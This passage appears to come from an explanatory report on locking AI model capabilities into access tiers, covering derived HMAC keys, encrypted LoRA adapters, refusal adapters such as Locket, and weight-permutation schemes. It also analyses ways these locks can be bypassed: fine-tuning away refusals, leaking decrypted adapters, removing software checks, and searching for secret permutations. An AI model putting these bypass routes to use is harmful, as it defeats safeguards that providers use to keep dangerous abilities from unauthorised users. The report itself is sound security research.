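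When individuals lose Blue approval because their security settings no longer qualify, they keep their ChatGPT accounts and chats. Correcting the settings does not automatically restore access, and they may have to verify their identity again. OpenAI can also suspend Blue for a user who remains identity-verified. An entitlement record can store these facts separately, so it can show that a user is verified but suspended, which a tier key cannot.

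### What derivation adds to an online check

If a server checks an entitlement record on every request, an ordinary credential linked to that record is as effective as a derived key at blocking a customer whose access has been withdrawn. Short-lived tokens make little difference to this comparison, because the service that issues them must look up the customer's current tier at each renewal.

Derivation does make some replacements easier. Suppose a Red Team customer gives a contractor its Defense secret, and the contractor leaks it. If each customer has its own keys and the keys have version numbers, the provider can move that customer's Defense key to version 2, and the customer can compute the new secret from its Red Team secret. With independent random keys, the customer would have to make one more call to the provider to get a new Defense key.

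The benefit is greater for a firm that creates keys offline for hundreds of AI agents. If the firm derives them all from a secret that works for one hour, they stop working when the hour ends. The provider can also revoke the keys sooner by refusing every key derived from that secret, even though it has no record of the individual agents. To do this, each request must identify the secret its key came from, and the server still needs an up-to-date list of secrets to refuse.

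## Can derived keys lock capabilities inside the model itself?

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, gives up the online check because users run the model on their own computers and the company never sees their requests. It could supply software that checks a tag before running the model, but a user could delete that check. A key can still control access if the model can't do the restricted work without it. A model locked this way is much closer to the encrypted files that cryptographers designed key assignment schemes to protect.

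### Encrypting an adapter under a tier key

To create tiers within a model, the provider needs a part it can lock separately, such as a fine-tuned adapter. If the whole model is encrypted under one key, anyone who can open it gets everything. One way to make an adapter is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. LoRA builds the correction by multiplying two thin tables. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, which has about 16.8 million entries, the thin tables might be 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096. Together they have 262,144 entries, or 1.6% as many.

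As an illustration, a provider could publish a general model that anyone can use, along with a blue adapter and a red adapter. It would encrypt each adapter under a key computed from that tier's secret:

`adapter key = HMAC(tier secret, "adapter")`

A customer with the red secret can compute the blue secret from it and open both adapters, while a customer with only the blue secret can open just the blue adapter. As far as public documents show, no AI company distributes tiers this way.

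Class keys suit this design because every red customer opens the same file. The provider could also encrypt the adapter key separately for each customer. With AES-GCM, a standard encryption method, each encrypted copy would take 60 bytes, or about 312 kilobytes for 5,200 customers. The provider could then trace a leaked customer key, but not a leaked adapter, because every customer decrypts the same one.

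Software for most of this already exists. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends a common file format for model weights to allow encrypted tensors, the tables of numbers that make up a model. The software encrypts each chosen tensor under its own random key, then encrypts those keys under a master key. The file's header stays readable, so existing tools can still find each tensor, and a digital signature reveals any tampering with the header. Zhu and colleagues suggest that users might encrypt only the fine-tuned parts of a model. In the illustration, the tier's adapter key would serve as the master key.

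Encrypting only an adapter also saves loading time. With PyTorch, a widely used AI library, the *CryptoTensors* software took about 25 seconds to load a fully encrypted model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.4 seconds for the unencrypted file. Copying data took up most of the extra time. For one large tensor, decryption took only about 14% of the loading time.

Encryption protects the adapter only until a customer decrypts it. *LoREnc* (2026), a paper on protecting models on users' devices, points out that running a fully encrypted model means loading the decrypted version into the device's memory. The same is true of an adapter, so a red customer could copy the decrypted red adapter and post it online.

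The restricted ability must also be in the adapter, not the base model. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) explains that a LoRA adapter adds to a network without locking the network's own weights, so the base model remains usable without the adapter, as a provider wants for general access. But if the base model can already write exploits and has only been trained to refuse, the red adapter would just remove the refusals. Anyone with the weights could do that without permission by fine-tuning. The provider would have to keep the restricted material out of the base model's training and teach it only to the adapter.

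### Adapters that a server selects

Researchers had already used adapters for access control, but ordinary software decided who could use them. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital where a cardiologist and a finance officer both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer can draw on patient records, while the finance officer's can draw only on payroll and supply costs.

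In *AdapterSwap*, an organisation sorts its documents by who may read them and trains a separate adapter on each group. When a user asks a question, a program ranks the adapters by relevance, excludes those the user isn't allowed to use and applies the most relevant of the rest to the base model.

Fleshman and colleagues tested this with pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a separate group. They gave the model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so a lower score means better prediction.

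| Base model | With access to the site's adapter | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2 | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 |

Withholding an adapter clearly withholds what it learned. However, the experiment tested the models' recall of particular pages, which is easier to confine to one adapter than a skill such as finding software flaws. The adapters were also unencrypted, so a user with copies of all the adapters could bypass the program that selects them.

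In the same experiments, using the two most relevant adapters together was much worse than using the best one alone. Perplexity rose from 1.9 to 34.8 for Mistral and from 3.1 to 588 for Gemma. Each test page belonged to only one adapter, so a second adapter had little to contribute. Even so, a red customer who opens both the red and blue adapters can't assume they will work well together. The provider could avoid the problem by training the red adapter to do everything the blue one does, but then red customers would have little use for the blue key.

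*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) uses adapters to take abilities away. It is meant for a chatbot company that sells features such as mathematics or coding separately. For each feature, the company trains an adapter that makes the model refuse requests for it. When a customer logs in, the company attaches the adapters for the features the customer hasn't bought.

Merging several of these adapters at first made the model refuse almost everything. He and colleagues fixed this by capping the merged adapter's strength in each layer at that of the strongest single adapter. In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, *Locket* blocked every ordinary request for locked features, and the most successful attack got past it 5% of the time. Performance on the unlocked features fell by at most 7 percentage points.

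*Locket* needs no secret key because the company runs the model and knows who its customers are. If customers held the weights, they could leave the refusal adapters off. They could also train the model further to undo a lock that opens when the user types a password into the prompt. For a downloaded model, the locked part therefore has to supply the ability, so that a user without the key doesn't have it.

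### Encrypting the most important weights

A provider could instead encrypt some of the model's weights. *Probabilistic Selective Encryption of Convolutional Neural Networks for Hierarchical Services* (Tian, Zhou and Duan, 2021) describes a method for offering several levels of service from one image network. The method selects the weights that matter most to the network's performance and encrypts them with random masks. Customers with higher permission levels can decrypt more of these weights and get better results.

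Each permission level in this scheme comes with a bundle of separate keys. The keys are not derived, so a higher key can't be used to compute a lower one. A hash chain could replace the bundle, since the levels form a simple ranking.

The levels offer the same service at different quality, so they also aren't capability tiers. A customer at a low level gets a classifier that makes more mistakes about everything. A language model provider would want its general tier to work well on every subject except the restricted ones, and degrading the whole model wouldn't achieve that.

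How much a provider must encrypt depends on the model. *TT-SEAL* (2026) cites one earlier method that encrypts 8% of a network's parameters and another for which 50% is enough. The second method was ineffective when *TT-SEAL* applied it to a compressed network, in which each stored number carries more information.

Other researchers have used derived keys to lock models, but without tiers. In *Deep-Lock* (2020), the owner uses a master key to generate a different key for every weight, then encrypts the weights. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that removes numbers the model needs for its calculations.

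The method shrinks the output of certain layers by secret amounts, which a later step has to reverse. If the output is a quarter of its proper size, for example, the later step must multiply it by 4. The published model might multiply it by only 0.2, leaving the user to supply the missing factor of 20. The owner uses HMAC to compute the missing factors from a master key. The owner also derives a separate key for each user from the same master key and encrypts that user's copy of the factors with it.

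Song and colleagues tried this on six small image classifiers. With the right key, average accuracy was 71.38%, compared with 71.39% for the original models, but the classifiers took nearly twice as long to run. The researchers also bypassed the software check of a user's credential. A version with all the factors built in then worked normally, but the full version still couldn't produce correct results because its calculation needs factors that come from the key.

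But every user recovers the same factors, so any user could publish them and unlock the model for everyone. Song and colleagues assume that authorised users do not share their keys.

### Two models in one set of weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to capability tiers. Its Tiered Language Models use one set of weights in two arrangements. The published arrangement is an ordinary public model. An authorised user also has a secret permutation, a list of parts to swap, that rearranges the weights into a private model with extra abilities. The permutation moves about 5% of the parameters without changing their values.

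A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which gather information from elsewhere in the text, and many smaller units called neurons. A swap exchanges a head or neuron in one layer with one in another, along with their weights. In a speed test, the key for the smaller of the two main test models had 2 head swaps and 878 neuron swaps.

These swaps would damage a model that had been trained normally. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly rearranged 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. A developer therefore has to choose the permutation before training begins, then train the model in two stages:

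1. **Training on public text.** Both arrangements learn to predict the same text. The developer adjusts the movable 5% of the weights only to improve the private arrangement, and adjusts the other 95% to improve both. Since the public arrangement has no influence over the movable weights, it learns to rely on the others.
2. **Training on private data.** The developer freezes the 95% and trains the movable weights, in the private arrangement, on the restricted material. The public model contains these weights too, in different positions, so the training includes a penalty for changing the public model's predictions.

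El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters on English web pages, then tested three kinds of private ability. They trained the larger model on Spanish. Its private arrangement steadily improved at predicting Spanish text while its public arrangement did not, and neither got worse at English.

In a separate test, the larger model also learned to follow instructions, and another AI model judged its answers on a standard set of instructions. The private arrangement's win rate rose from about 50% to more than 85%, while the public arrangement's fell to about 15%.

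The smaller model memorised 400 biographies of invented people, each giving an age, profession, hobby and salary. It recalled all 400 perfectly in the private arrangement and none in the public arrangement.

Training both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the computation. When the researchers included the private arrangement in only one step out of 20, the extra computation fell to about 5% and the private model was only slightly worse. The smaller model's public arrangement also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same performance.

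### The three-tier test

The same method can produce a hierarchy. El Feghali and colleagues built a 180-million-parameter model with three private tiers. Each tier has its own key, which moves a different 5% of the parameters. They trained the tiers in order, using 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for each language.

| Tier | Keys the user applies | Language taught at this tier |
|---|---|---|
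| Public | None | None beyond the original English |
| 1 | Key 1 | German |
| 2 | Keys 1 and 2 | Turkish |
| 3 | Keys 1, 2 and 3 | Spanish |

Each tier learned its language, and a further penalty during training kept training on later languages from erasing the earlier ones. The public model's prediction error on English varied by less than 0.005, compared with a gap of about 0.34 between the 180-million-parameter and 650-million-parameter models.

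The tiers in this test form a chain, in which each tier includes the ones below it. If neither the cyber tier nor the biology tier included the other, some customers would apply the cyber key without the biology key, and others the reverse. The developer would also have to train the model for each of those combinations, which El Feghali and colleagues did not test.

### Trying to break the permutation

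El Feghali and colleagues tested the lock in three ways on the model that had memorised the biographies. They first applied random portions of the correct key, starting with 5% of the swaps. Recall stayed near zero until more than 90% of the swaps were in place, then rose steeply.

A partial leak is therefore of little immediate use, but the rest of the key may still be easy to find. Someone who knows 90% of a 256-bit encryption key has only about 26 bits left to guess, or 67 million possibilities, which a computer can try quickly. A good cipher is strong because nobody knows a practical attack much better than trying every key, but the permutation hasn't been shown to be that hard to attack. An attacker might be able to try a few swaps at a time and keep those that slightly improve the model's predictions, even before the model gets any whole answer right.

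In the second test, an attacker without the key trained the public model on half the biographies. After 100 passes through this half, the model recalled none of the other half. It did no better than a model never trained on any of the biographies.

Invented biographies are easy to lock because one person's salary can't be inferred from another's. A skill such as Spanish is harder to lock, because anyone with enough Spanish text could train the public model to use it, whether or not a private arrangement already had that skill. The lock can withhold the results of the developer's private training, but it can't stop someone with similar data from repeating that training.

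The third test looked for traces of the key in the published weights. After private training, the movable neurons tended to have smaller weights than the others. A simple detector that used this difference had an F1 score of about 54%, where 100% would mean finding every movable neuron with no false alarms. The researchers gave the detector the number of movable neurons, which a real attacker might not know.

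An attacker who finds out which neurons the key swaps still needs to know how they pair up. Suppose a model has six neurons and the key swaps two pairs. There are 45 possible keys, but an attacker who knows which four neurons move has only three left to try. With 878 pairs, the number of possible pairings has more than 2,400 digits. Trying them all is impossible, so a successful attack would need a shortcut.

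El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may exist. They offer no proof of security and did not test attacks that search for the permutation systematically or study the model's internal activity. Both models are far smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model in the *CryptoTensors* tests. The tests use languages and biographies in place of dangerous abilities that models this small can't demonstrate.

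On present evidence, an encrypted adapter is a stronger lock than the private arrangement, because cryptographers have tried for decades to break AES without finding a practical attack. It may also hold as much capability. In the Spanish test with the smaller model, an adapter with 1% as many parameters as the model performed about as well as the private arrangement.

El Feghali and colleagues prefer permutations partly because their keys are small. They calculate that the smaller model's key could fit in about 6 kilobytes, compared with 3 megabytes for the adapter. But a provider can remove that advantage by publishing an encrypted adapter and keeping only a 32-byte key secret. The provider can also add an adapter later without retraining the base model. The permutation's main advantages are that researchers can still see every number in the model and that one set of weights can serve every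 tier.

### One seed for all the tiers

Some published model locks use derived keys and others offer levels of access, but none of those described here does both.

| Design | Levels of access | How the keys are related |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep-Lock* | One | A master key generates a key for each weight |
| Tian and colleagues | Several levels of quality | Each level has a bundle of separate keys |
| Zhu and colleagues | Depends on the file's access rules | A master key encrypts random keys |
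| Song and colleagues | One | A master key generates the missing factors and each user's key |
| El Feghali and colleagues | One or three private tiers | Each tier adds a separate key |

A tier 3 user of the three-language model needs all three keys. The developer could instead generate the permutations from a single seed by hashing downward, as in a derivation tree. This is an untested illustration. The developer picks the tier 3 seed at random and computes:

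`tier 2 seed = HMAC(tier 3 seed, "derive: tier 2")`

`tier 1 seed = HMAC(tier 2 seed, "derive: tier 1")`

Each tier also gets a separate key for generating its permutation:

`shuffle key = HMAC(tier seed, "shuffle")`

The developer publishes a list of the units that each tier can move. The user's software then turns a shuffle key into a permutation as follows:

1. It applies HMAC under the shuffle key to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, which produces a long series of random-looking numbers.
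2. It uses these numbers to shuffle the tier's list of units.
3. It swaps the first unit on the shuffled list with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. If a pair comes from the same layer, it replaces the second unit with the next one on the list from a different layer.

Suppose tier 1 can move six neurons, with 1A and 1B in layer 1, 2A and 2B in layer 2, and 3A and 3B in layer 3. If the shuffled order is 2B, 1A, 3A, 1B, 3B, 2A, the software swaps 2B with 1A, 3A with 1B, and 3B with 2A.

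A tier 2 user can compute the tier 1 seed and apply both permutations, but can't compute the tier 3 seed.

A model with derived permutations should train as well as one with random permutations. If it trained noticeably worse, developers could use the training results to tell HMAC's output from random numbers, which should be infeasible. For the same reason, deriving the permutations should not make them noticeably easier to attack. It wouldn't make them harder to attack either, since someone who worked out the permutation from the published weights would not need the seed.

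The chain also saves very little storage. The developer could instead give a tier 3 user three independent seeds, which would take 96 bytes instead of 32, a negligible difference for a model file of several hundred megabytes. Under either scheme, a tier 3 user could just as easily give a colleague a tier 1 seed without contacting the developer, by deriving it from the chain or by copying the separate seed.

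Replacing a key would take far more work than in any of the API designs, because the model works only with the permutations it was trained on. If the tier 3 seed leaked, the developer would have to choose a new one, which would change both lower seeds, and then train a new model. With independent seeds, the developer could keep the lower permutations but would still need to train the model for the new tier 3 permutation.

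Every customer in a tier must also use the same permutation, so the seeds are class keys, and a leaked seed would not show who leaked it.

### Copies that nobody can recall

An API provider can withdraw access by refusing requests, but this doesn't work once a user has both the weights and the key. The user can disconnect from the internet, keep using the private model indefinitely and give copies of the weights and key to other people. The same applies to an adapter that a customer has decrypted. New keys can protect a later release, but the old release will keep working.

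Special hardware can make copying harder. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design for chips that run AI models on users' devices. Each device has a private key fixed in its hardware, which ordinary software can't read. The developer encrypts the model's weights and sends the decryption key in a form that only that device can open. A protected part of the chip passes the key directly to the circuit that decrypts the weights, and a hardware barrier keeps other software from reading the decrypted weights.

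A customer with such a device could use a red adapter without having a copy to post online. However, the adapter would run only on suitable chips, and its protection would depend on the hardware resisting attack. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* also relies on protected hardware but excludes attacks on that hardware from its analysis.

The provider could also require the device to request a key each time it loads the model. A *CryptoTensors* file can contain the address of a key server and the rules for releasing the master key. The server checks those rules before sending the key, so it could refuse a customer whose approval had ended. On an ordinary computer, the customer could save the key or the decrypted weights after the first request and never contact the server again. If the hardware erased both when the model closed, the provider could cut the customer off at the next load, but the customer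 would again depend on an online check.
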